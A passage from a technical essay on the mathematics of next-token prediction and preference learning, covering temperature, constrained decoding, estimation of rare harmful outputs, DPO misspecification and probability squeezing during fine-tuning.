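An autoregressive model has to choose between "By" and "Unknown" before it gets to any name. To reproduce the same distribution, its logit for "By" must be $\log(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.10$, and its logit for "Unknown" must be $\log 2 = 0.69$. Softmax then gives "By" 0.6 and "Unknown" 0.4, and the next step splits the 0.6 equally among the names. The logit for "By" thus contains the log-sum of everything that could follow it. In general, write $s$ for the text so far, $r(s, y)$ for the part of the score that token $y$ earns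 immediately, and $q(s, y)$ for the logit. Blondel and colleagues' mapping is

$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + \log \sum_{y'} \exp q(sy, y')$$

where $sy$ is the text with $y$ appended. For the end marker the sum drops out, because nothing follows. If the reward arrives only at the end of a response, as it usually does in preference learning, $r$ is zero everywhere else, and the earlier logits consist entirely of information about the future.

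Converting an autoregressive model into an energy-based one takes far less computation than the reverse. The first conversion subtracts the log-sums along a response, which takes on the order of $VT$ operations for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a response of $T$ tokens. The reverse conversion works backwards from the ends of all possible responses, which takes on the order of $V^T$ operations. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and responses of only ten tokens, that is about $10^{47}$ operations. Nobody performs the reverse conversion explicitly, but reinforcement learning approximates it by adjusting the logits from sampled responses, so Blondel and colleagues describe post-training as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one.

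Their equivalence assumes unrestricted functions, as if the model stored a separate, freely adjustable number for every token in every context. For a real network, with its shared hidden state, they prove that if no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$ in any context, the KL divergence between the two models is at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the response length in tokens. For a response of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 10, which would still allow a typical response to have a probability 22,000 times too low. Real errors may partly cancel, so the bound is probably pessimistic. They also show that a Transformer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired, but the result they rely on needs a hidden dimension that grows with the vocabulary, so the softmax bottleneck applies again once the proof moves from ideal functions to networks.

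The equivalence refutes the argument, made by critics of next-token prediction, that training a model to predict one token at a time makes it structurally short-sighted. The best possible next-token predictor takes all futures into account, since its logits contain the sums over them. Blondel and colleagues conclude that planning failures come from the difficulty of reaching that optimum. They trained both kinds of model on artificial data with a vocabulary and lengths small enough to compute every sum exactly, and both reached the same loss at nearly the same speed. This is weak evidence about large models, where the sums have vastly more terms. The researchers acknowledge that the autoregressive network has the harder task, because it must estimate the value of all continuations from the preceding text alone.

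In some cases, computing the ideal logits is infeasible. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs a model that writes $m$ random bits and then checks whether they satisfy a given logical formula. The model ends the text immediately if they do and writes one more symbol first if they don't. Every next-token probability is easy to compute. But the probability that the text stops right after the bits equals the fraction of bit strings that satisfy the formula, and computing that fraction exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If a reward favored texts of that length, the ideal logits would have to encode these counts. No known efficient algorithm can compute them for every formula, so a network with a fixed amount of computation per token presumably can't either.

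A next-token model can plan in principle, but no practical model plans perfectly in every case. Energy-based models have the same difficulty, because drawing a fair sample from one requires the same sums. Researchers who train energy-based models for text mostly move this computation from the logits to the sampling.

### Temperature per token and per response

The sums over futures also explain why lowering the temperature can make a model's most likely response rarer. Decoding programs apply temperature to each token separately. One could instead apply it to whole responses by raising each response's probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalizing once. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two methods differ, and call the belief that they are the same a common misconception.

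In the poem example at a temperature of 0.5, the token-wise method squares 0.6 and 0.4 and rescales, so "By" rises to 0.69 and "Unknown" falls to 0.31. The response-wise method squares the probabilities of the four whole responses (0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4) and rescales, so "Unknown" rises to 0.57.

| Response | Temperature 1 | 0.5 per token | 0.5 per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Adams | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
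| By Brown | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| By Clark | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Unknown | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

At temperature 1/2, token-wise temperature adds up the probabilities of all responses that begin with a given token and then squares the sum, whereas response-wise temperature squares each response's probability before adding. A first token with many continuations, none of them very likely, is therefore chosen more often under token-wise temperature. At temperature zero, token-wise sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always starts with "By" and then picks a name, because the names together are more likely than "Unknown", even though "Unknown" is twice as likely as any single name.

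Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap. Let $\alpha = 1/T$, and let $H_\alpha$ be the Rényi entropy of what follows a token, a measure of how spread out its continuations are. Switching from token-wise to response-wise temperature multiplies the odds of token $a$ against token $b$ by

$$\exp\big((1 - \alpha)(H_\alpha(a) - H_\alpha(b))\big)$$

Here $\alpha = 2$, the entropy after "By" is $\log 3$ and the entropy after "Unknown" is zero, so the factor is one third. This changes the odds of "By" against "Unknown" from 9:4 to 3:4. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes that the two methods always agree on the last token, because no tokens follow it. According to *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), they agree on whole responses only if the per-token normalizing sums have the same product for every response, which is almost never true of a real model.

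Post-training can change the response-wise temperature. Tomihari and Sato show that if the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for a response, the optimum of KL-penalized training is the reference distribution raised to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, this is a response-wise temperature of 0.5, shown in the last column of the table. A developer cannot get the same distribution by lowering the temperature setting in a decoding program.

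Sampling from the sharpened distribution takes more computation. Karan and Du start with a draft, pick a random position, regenerate everything after it, and accept or reject the new version according to its probability relative to the old one. With enough repetitions, the distribution of the drafts converges to the sharpened one. On math problems, base models sampled this way, with no further training, nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning, and on some coding tasks they did better. The base models already gave good whole responses a high probability, but ordinary token-by-token sampling did not favor them enough, which is an expression failure in the terms of the first section.

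The sampler is slow because each response requires many regenerations. *Power-SMC* (2026) reduces the delay by extending several partial responses in parallel and reweighting them at each step. Tomihari and Sato instead train a model on samples from the sharpened distribution so that ordinary sampling approximates it. They report accuracy that can match or exceed the slow sampler's. An efficient exact method for all models is unlikely, because probability concentrates on the most likely response as the response-wise temperature approaches zero, and Pachet and Roy prove that finding this response is NP-hard in general.

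It is unclear whether response-wise temperature would help with abstention. It helps in the poem example because the model has one way to say "Unknown" and three ways to guess. If a model had twenty ways to say it didn't know, and one wrong answer was more likely than any of them, sharpening whole responses would favor the wrong answer. Karan and Du tested reasoning, coding and general instructions, so their results don't show whether it would help with abstention.

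### Banning a string and conditioning on its absence

Since training to the KL-penalized optimum leaves every response possible, a developer who wants to be certain that a response never appears has to intervene in decoding. The usual method is masking, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before each token is chosen and rescales the rest. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that masking, unlike prompting or fine-tuning, makes some texts impossible to generate.

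But masking also changes the probabilities of the texts it allows. Suppose a model starts with "a" half the time and with something harmless otherwise. After "a" it writes "b" with probability 0.98 and "c" with probability 0.02. The developer bans "ab". The model still starts with "a" half the time, because "a" by itself is allowed, but it can then only write "c". The probability of "ac" therefore rises from 1% to 50%.

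The alternative is exact conditioning, which keeps the relative probabilities of all allowed texts. The allowed texts have a total probability of 0.51, so "ac" gets 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%. The KL-penalized optimum approaches this conditioned distribution as the reward of banned texts goes to minus infinity. The conditioned distribution therefore has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution that never produces "ab", at 0.67 compared with 1.96 for the masked distribution.

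A sampler that generates text from left to right can condition exactly on a constraint by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if that token is chosen, then rescaling. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states this as a theorem. In the example, the chance is 0.02 after "a" and 1 after the harmless start, so their probabilities of 0.5 each become weights of 0.01 and 0.5 before rescaling. Masking replaces the chance with 1 if any allowed continuation exists and 0 otherwise.

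*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A model writes five random bits, and if the first is 0, the grammar requires the rest to be 0 too. Seventeen texts are valid and should be equally likely, but masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in seventeen.

Computing the chance of success exactly is hard in general, by Pachet and Roy's proof about texts of a fixed length. Some cases stay easy. A required opening is trivial, since the model just starts from it, and for models that keep only a bounded summary of the past, standard algorithms handle any constraint that a finite-state machine can check. Language models depend on the entire preceding text, so for them researchers mostly approximate:

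- Rejection sampling draws complete responses and discards those that break the rule. It is exact, but it becomes very slow when few responses comply.
- Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, grow several weighted partial responses in parallel and use a simpler statistical model to predict which ones can still succeed. Plain masking slowed generation by a factor of 1.08, and the predictive version by 3.1 to 10.2, depending on the size of the helper model.
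- Özgü and colleagues train a small classifier on 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar to estimate the chance of success, and add its logarithm to the logits. Their full-feature versions cut the KL divergence from the exact distribution to between a quarter and a fifth of masking's, on average, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. An older method that corrects itself by repeated sampling was up to 20 times slower than masking.

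The gains in usefulness are smaller than the gains in KL divergence. On a benchmark in which models write database queries, Dang and colleagues raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight parallel responses. With a single response, their predictive method did worse than masking (56.2% against 59.8%). They also fixed a more basic flaw in ordinary masking, which allows any step that could eventually lead to a valid text, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit.

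These experiments enforce formats such as database queries and function calls, which unconstrained models often violate. Harmful text, by contrast, is usually already rare after training. If "b" followed "a" only once in a thousand times, masking would give "a" a probability of 0.5, and exact conditioning would give 0.49975. Rejection would discard one draw in 2,000. A ban therefore works well as a backstop after training but badly as a substitute for it, because the more probable the banned string is under the model, the more masking pushes the model into continuations that it would otherwise almost never write. A ban also covers only the strings on its list, and most harmful content has too many wordings to list.

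### Whether tiny probabilities matter at scale

A model that answers $n$ requests, with probability $p_i$ of a bad response to request $i$, gives at least one bad response with probability

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the aggregate risk. At a million requests a day, the earlier remainder of 7 in 100,000 means about 68 bad responses daily. At $\beta = 0.5$ there would be about one every two days, and at $\beta = 0.1$ effectively none would ever occur. So preserved support is a practical problem only when the reward gap is small compared with $\beta$, or when training stops well short of the optimum.

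Researchers need ways to estimate how small the probabilities of a real model's outputs are without drawing billions of samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in Transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a particular token got the highest logit. They measured the true frequencies with about 4 billion samples per distribution and kept tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

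The best methods searched for inputs that trigger the token and then corrected for the search, a technique called importance sampling. A second approach, which fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated, did worse but still better than plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that Wu and Hilton calibrated every method with the true frequencies, which a developer would not have. Without that calibration, the input searches often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which searches among activations instead of inputs, was the most accurate or nearly so when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they should for a catastrophic failure, the older extrapolation method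 did best because it tends to overestimate.

These two studies provide little evidence about softmax, however, because both use greedy decoding. The model always gives the same output to the same input, so a rare output can come only from a rare input. Replacing softmax with a function that gives unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero would not change any of the output frequencies in either study, as long as the top token stayed the same.

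Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study the randomness in models' outputs. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 responses to each at a temperature of 1. Another model judged whether the responses were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
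|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would mark 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge's error rate on that model's responses is at most about one in 50,000, so the large differences between models are probably real. The models are also small by current standards. Still, a test that takes one greedy response per request clearly misses most of what repeated sampling finds.

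A rare harmful response need not contain a rare token, so softmax's lack of exact zeros may not be the cause. Ten tokens in a row with a probability of 0.4 each have a joint probability of about one in 10,000, and no common truncation rule would reliably remove any of them. Other harmful responses may depend on one very unlikely opening word, which truncation would remove. The comparison with greedy decoding does not show which kind is more common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. The model gave high probabilities to some completions that scored far above the training text on a readability index.

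To estimate the probability of rare outputs, Angell and colleagues shift a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids building a second model by devoting more of the sampling to partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare output. The paper describes the analysis of rare events in language models as still at an early stage.

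Angell and colleagues found that the probability of a harmful response depended heavily on how a request was worded. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million, but for the worst paraphrase it was 19%. A developer who reduced the probability to one in a million for the tested wording would therefore know very little about the other wordings.

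Jones and colleagues use this variation to forecast risk across many more requests than they test. They measure the probability of a bad output for each request in a small test set, then extrapolate from how the highest values grow with the number of requests. From 900 requests they predicted the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users' requests resemble the test set, which an attacker's will not. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves a general theorem that covers attackers. If the model's distribution is a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved part, and prompts can distinguish the two well enough, then some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behavior that keeps a nonzero probability.

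## What proofs say about preference learning when the model cannot fit every reward

A network can reach the KL-penalized optimum only if some setting of its weights produces that distribution. When no setting does, reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model still has an optimum at least as good as the reference model, but DPO's optimum can be worse, even with perfect data and optimization.

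### The step that assumes an unrestricted model

DPO replaces the reward with the implicit reward, which comes from the formula for the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues derive that formula for a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can be any distribution over responses. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because for every reward function, some distribution has an implicit reward that ranks all responses the same way. The proof is correct, but a given network may be unable to produce that distribution.

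*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when the model cannot fit every reward. The unrestricted case amounts to a table with one adjustable number for every pair of prompt and response. With the vocabulary from the earlier examples, each prompt has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, whereas a typical open model has perhaps 8 billion weights. As the weights vary, the model's implicit rewards form a surface with at most 8 billion dimensions in a far larger space. A reward function chosen at random would almost certainly lie off this surface. Human preferences are far from random, so they may lie close to it, but the theory doesn't establish how close.

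When the model cannot represent $\pi^*$, the two methods optimize for different things. By the identity in the last section, reinforcement learning selects the available policy $\pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The reference model is an available policy with zero penalty, so the best policy must have at least as much reward as the reference.

DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues assume that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the loss for reward models. They prove that with unlimited data DPO then minimizes

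$$\sum_{y, y'} n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(y) - r_\theta(y')\big)\Big)$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of a policy with weights $\theta$, and $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times people compared the two responses. (The full sum also runs over prompts.) In words, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface, and the projection gives more weight to the pairs that people compared more often. If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise they decide where the policy ends up. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can give.

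### Three responses and one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A model has three possible responses: a fair one with a true reward of 2, the best one with a reward of 3, and the worst one with a reward of 1. It has a single weight $\theta$, and the probabilities are

$$(p_{\text{fair}},\ p_{\text{best}},\ p_{\text{worst}}) = \frac{(e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1)}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}$$

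This is the three-token model with a one-number hidden state from the section on single tokens. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability one third and the expected reward is 2.00.

Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$ for the fair response, $-\beta\theta$ for the best and 0 for the worst. People prefer the fair response to the worst one 73% of the time. The policy can match this preference only if $\theta$ is positive, which also ranks the best response below the worst. If most of the comparisons are between the fair and the worst response, DPO still learns a positive $\theta$.

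At $\theta = 0.5$, the fair response has a probability of 0.51, the best 0.19 and the worst 0.31. The expected reward has fallen to 1.88. In general it is

$$2 - \frac{1 - e^{-\theta}}{e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta} + 1}$$

which is below 2 for every positive $\theta$. Following the reward itself would have led the other way. A small increase in $\theta$ from zero moves probability from the best response to the fair one and leaves the worst unchanged, so the derivative of the expected reward is $(2 - 3)/3 = -1/3$. A gradient step on the reward therefore makes $\theta$ negative.

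Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example with 50 comparisons of the fair and the worst response and 5 comparisons of each remaining pair. Their results match $\beta = 1$, and the table adds the exact optimum of reinforcement learning at that value.

| Policy | θ | Fair (2) | Best (3) | Worst (1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, unequal counts | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
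| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact optimum | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

Two variants of DPO, called IPO and DPOP, made the same mistake on the unequal counts but moved less far, to $\theta = 0.10$.

The loss in this example uses the exact preference frequencies that unlimited comparisons by people who follow the Bradley–Terry model would produce, and the optimizer finds the exact minimum. Collecting more data in the same proportions would therefore change nothing. The training loss does not reveal the problem either, since it falls from 0.693 to 0.669 per comparison while the expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.90. This is a more serious failure than likelihood displacement, because the best response also falls behind a response that people like less.

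If people compare the best response equally often with the fair one and the worst one, DPO goes wrong once they compare the fair and worst responses with each other more than about 3.6 times as often as they compare the best response with either one. An imbalance of this size isn't extreme for real data, because a typical preference dataset has one pair of responses per prompt, so nearly all the possible pairs have a count of zero.

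Equal counts don't always fix the problem either. Suppose the reference model has $\theta = 2$, so it already gives the fair response 87% and the best one only 1.6%. With equal counts and $\beta = 1$, DPO lowers $\theta$ to 1.57. Most of the probability the fair response loses now goes to the worst one, and the expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can also leave a model preferring the worse of two responses. This can happen when the reference model strongly favors the worse response and $\beta$ is large. But as in the first section's toy model, this preference results from the objective's compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model, and a smaller $\beta$ fixes it. In the three-response example, changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because DPO's $\theta$ has the wrong sign at every $\beta$.

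If the hidden state had two numbers instead of one, and the output matrix had suitable rows, the model could represent any positive distribution over three responses. The true reward would then lie on the surface, and DPO would find the right policy whatever the counts. This example is therefore a softmax bottleneck, and a representation failure in the terms of the first section.

The theorem is about limited models in general, though. A large network's hidden layers share their weights across all prompts and responses, so a change that improves one answer can harm another even if the output layer could represent both. The earlier results suggest that the output layer can usually handle a few competing tokens, so these shared weights are probably the tighter limit in practice.

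### Extra variables that absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that adds one adjustable number $\delta$ for each response in the training data. Developers discard these numbers after training. With $\Delta$ again standing for $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

Without another constraint, the extra numbers could fit all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. So AuxDPO also penalizes the squared length of the average of $\delta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. When this average is zero, a gradient step from the reference model with $\delta$ as the reward would not change the weights, so the extra numbers can hold only the part of the reward that the policy couldn't have learned from.

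In the three-response example, the constraint requires the fair and the best response to have the same $\delta$. The true rewards split up as

$$(2,\ 3,\ 1) = (-0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0) + (2.5,\ 2.5,\ 1)$$

The policy can express the first part, with $\beta\theta = -0.5$, and $\delta$ accounts for the rest. Together they fit every comparison exactly, so the counts no longer affect the result. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.50$ and an expected reward of 2.20 with either set of counts.

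That is better than DPO but short of the exact optimum, because the method relies on an approximation that holds when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. Near $\theta = 0$, the objective of reinforcement learning in the example is approximately

$$2 - \frac{\theta}{3} - \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3}\,\theta^2$$

and its maximum is at $\theta = -1/(2\beta)$. For a general network, the same calculation gives a natural gradient step, a gradient step on the reward rescaled by how strongly each weight affects the output distribution. At $\beta = 10$, the approximate solution is −0.050 and the exact one is −0.053. At $\beta = 1$, they are −0.5 and −1.0.

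The values of $\beta$ used in practice are smaller still. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Whether a value counts as large depends on the scale of the rewards, but AuxDPO's guarantee may well not apply to ordinary training runs. The projection theorem holds for any $\beta$.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU-Pro, which contains ten-option exam questions, and RewardBench 2, which contains prompts with better and worse responses. They trained each model on either part of the same benchmark or UltraFeedback, a large collection of general preference data, then measured how often it scored the better response higher. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. Its gain over the untrained model exceeded DPO's by 6 to 11 percentage points after training on the same benchmark, and by 6 to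 29 points after training on UltraFeedback. IPO did better than AuxDPO in one case.

They also had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model write its own answers to the exam questions:

| Training method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

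DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the model's accuracy in some subjects. In history, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%.

These improvements are large, but they are only moderate evidence that misspecification was the problem. When billions of weights are trainable, the gradients of the few responses in a training batch almost never cancel, so the penalty is zero only if every $\delta$ is zero. Gopalan and colleagues therefore add a small bonus that keeps the $\delta$ values away from zero. Their proof doesn't cover this compromise, which could help for some other reason, such as making the model fit individual comparisons less tightly.

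Training fewer weights tests the theory more directly. When the researchers trained only the last block of the network, or small add-on matrices inside it, AuxDPO again did much better than DPO. A limited model class would explain this, and both methods used the same output layer. But AuxDPO's lead when all weights were trainable is harder to interpret, because the limit should matter least there.

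### Reading the reward from token probabilities or from a separate head

The guarantee for reinforcement learning assumes an accurate reward model. But a reward model is also a network with a limited number of weights, trained on the same kind of loss, so it projects the true reward onto the rewards it can express. In theory, it helps because the rewards it can express can differ from those the policy can express. In the three-response example, a reward model with one free number per response would fit every comparison, and reinforcement learning would then move the one-parameter policy in the right direction.

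In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the separate reward model is more accurate in practice. They trained two versions from the same language model, with the same preference data and loss, and changed only how they computed the reward. One version put a linear head on the hidden state at the end of the response, as in an ordinary reward model. The other used DPO's implicit reward, which comes from the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. They then measured how often each version ranked unseen pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and averaged the results over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

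| Training data | Test data | Separate head | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Unseen chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Unseen chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Unseen math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate head did much better when the wording changed but the content stayed similar. It had no such advantage on new subjects, and after training on chat it was 10 points worse on math and code, which Razin and colleagues do not explain.

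A smaller experiment shows the effect of wording more starkly. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate head was right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. A model that had learned nothing about the paraphrases would have scored about 50%, so training had reversed their order.

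The output layer explains part of this. Suppose the preferred response is the single token "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". The difference between their log-probabilities is the difference between their logits, $(w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$. If the hidden layers are frozen, training changes only these two rows of the output matrix. The rows for "Sure" and "Nope" do not change, so the implicit reward is equal for those two responses, however long training lasts. A separate head instead learns a direction in the space of hidden states. If the hidden state after "Sure" is similar to the one after "Yes", the head will rank "Sure" correctly too. Razin and colleagues prove both results for one-token responses and frozen hidden layers.

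With longer responses, the effect on a paraphrase can become negative. Take a token $v$ from the preferred training response and a token $v'$ from an unseen response. Training on $v$ changes the log-probability of $v'$ in proportion to the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by

$$\mathbb{1}[v = v'] - p(v' \mid c) - p(v \mid c') + \sum_u p(u \mid c)\,p(u \mid c')$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are the contexts of $v$ and $v'$, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose that both contexts give "Yes" 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and "No" 0.1. Training on "Yes" then has a coefficient of +0.42 for "Yes" and −0.48 for "Sure". "Sure" loses because it competes with "Yes" for the same probability. The rejected response contributes similar terms with the opposite sign. These balance out for one-token responses, but they need not for longer ones, where the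 contexts differ. The derivation again assumes frozen hidden layers, although all the weights were trainable in the experiments.

Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. One was that DPO's version has a harder task because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. To check this, they trained both versions to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. These routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit reward recognized 99.3% of them correctly in new networks, compared with 98.0% for the separate head, yet the same model couldn't produce a single correct route. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap on ordinary preference data, and neither did training the separate head on the hidden states at every token.

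Both versions can fit their training data perfectly and still differ on new wording, so this is a learning failure, separate from the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe. The trouble seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, as DPO does. It isn't a general defect of softmax or the output matrix. Razin and colleagues also studied a design that asks the language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. That reward passes through the output layer too, but their main conclusions about the separate head also held for it. Reinforcement learning also has to adjust the probabilities of a response's tokens, but the policy generates new responses during training, so a reward model can give "Sure" a high score whenever the policy produces it.

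## Training experiments on pushing outputs down

Much of post-training lowers the probability of particular outputs. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response in each pair relative to the preferred one, reinforcement learning penalizes responses that score badly, and unlearning suppresses text that a model should forget. Because probabilities add up to one, other outputs must become more likely. In experiments, these are often outputs that no training example favored, and sometimes even the preferred response becomes less likely.

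### Where one step sends the probability

Suppose a model gives the tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, and a training step pushes down D. If only D's logit fell, the other three would grow by the same tiny factor, at most 1.001. But gradient descent on $\log p_D$ changes every logit. For a target token $k$ and a step of size $\eta$, the changes are

$$z_k \to z_k - \eta(1 - p_k), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

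With $\eta = 1$, D's logit falls by 0.999, while A's rises by 0.9, B's by 0.09 and C's by 0.009. The last column of the table shows a step of the same size applied to A instead.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.954 | 0.882 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

D had only 0.001 to lose, yet A gained 0.054. Nearly all of that came from B and C, which lost more than half of their probability although the training example did not involve them. For small steps, the change for a token $i$ other than the target is

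$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\,\Big(p_i + p_k - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

So a token gains probability only if its current probability exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$. When the target is D, this threshold is 0.817, and only A is above it. When the target is A, the threshold is negative, and all the other tokens gain. All non-target tokens also gain if the distribution is flat.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that pushing down the probability of one class always raises the probability of the most likely other class. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the class being pushed down is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in preference training, because pretrained models have peaked distributions and usually assign low probability to responses written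 by people or other models.

Two later studies reproduced the effect in bare softmax models, which have no hidden layers that could cause it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested models with 50 and 1,000 classes. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, used three classes. They first trained the model towards class 0, to imitate supervised fine-tuning, and then pushed down class 1. Class 2 fell along with class 1, and class 0 rose.

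### The same pattern in language models

When Ren and Sutherland trained language models with DPO, the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely. None of the various similar responses they tracked became more likely either. The squeezing effect could explain this, since the probability can collect on the model's most likely response, which is usually neither the preferred nor the rejected one. The decline was worse after longer supervised fine-tuning, presumably because longer fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked.

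Mouiche and Bahi measured how DPO on a dataset of human preferences between chat responses changed the output probabilities of Pythia-410M, a small language model. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 on average, so a typical one became about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35, while that of the most likely output rose by 5.85. Training went well by DPO's measure, because the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 14.45.

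The size of the drop varies widely between models. On the same data, the preferred responses lost 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. When LLaMA-7B was trained on UltraFeedback instead, the preferred responses gained 1.13. All of these models have a softmax output and were trained with the same loss, so neither can explain the differences. Model size can't explain the gap between Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B either, because both have 7 billion parameters.

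### How a preferred token can lose

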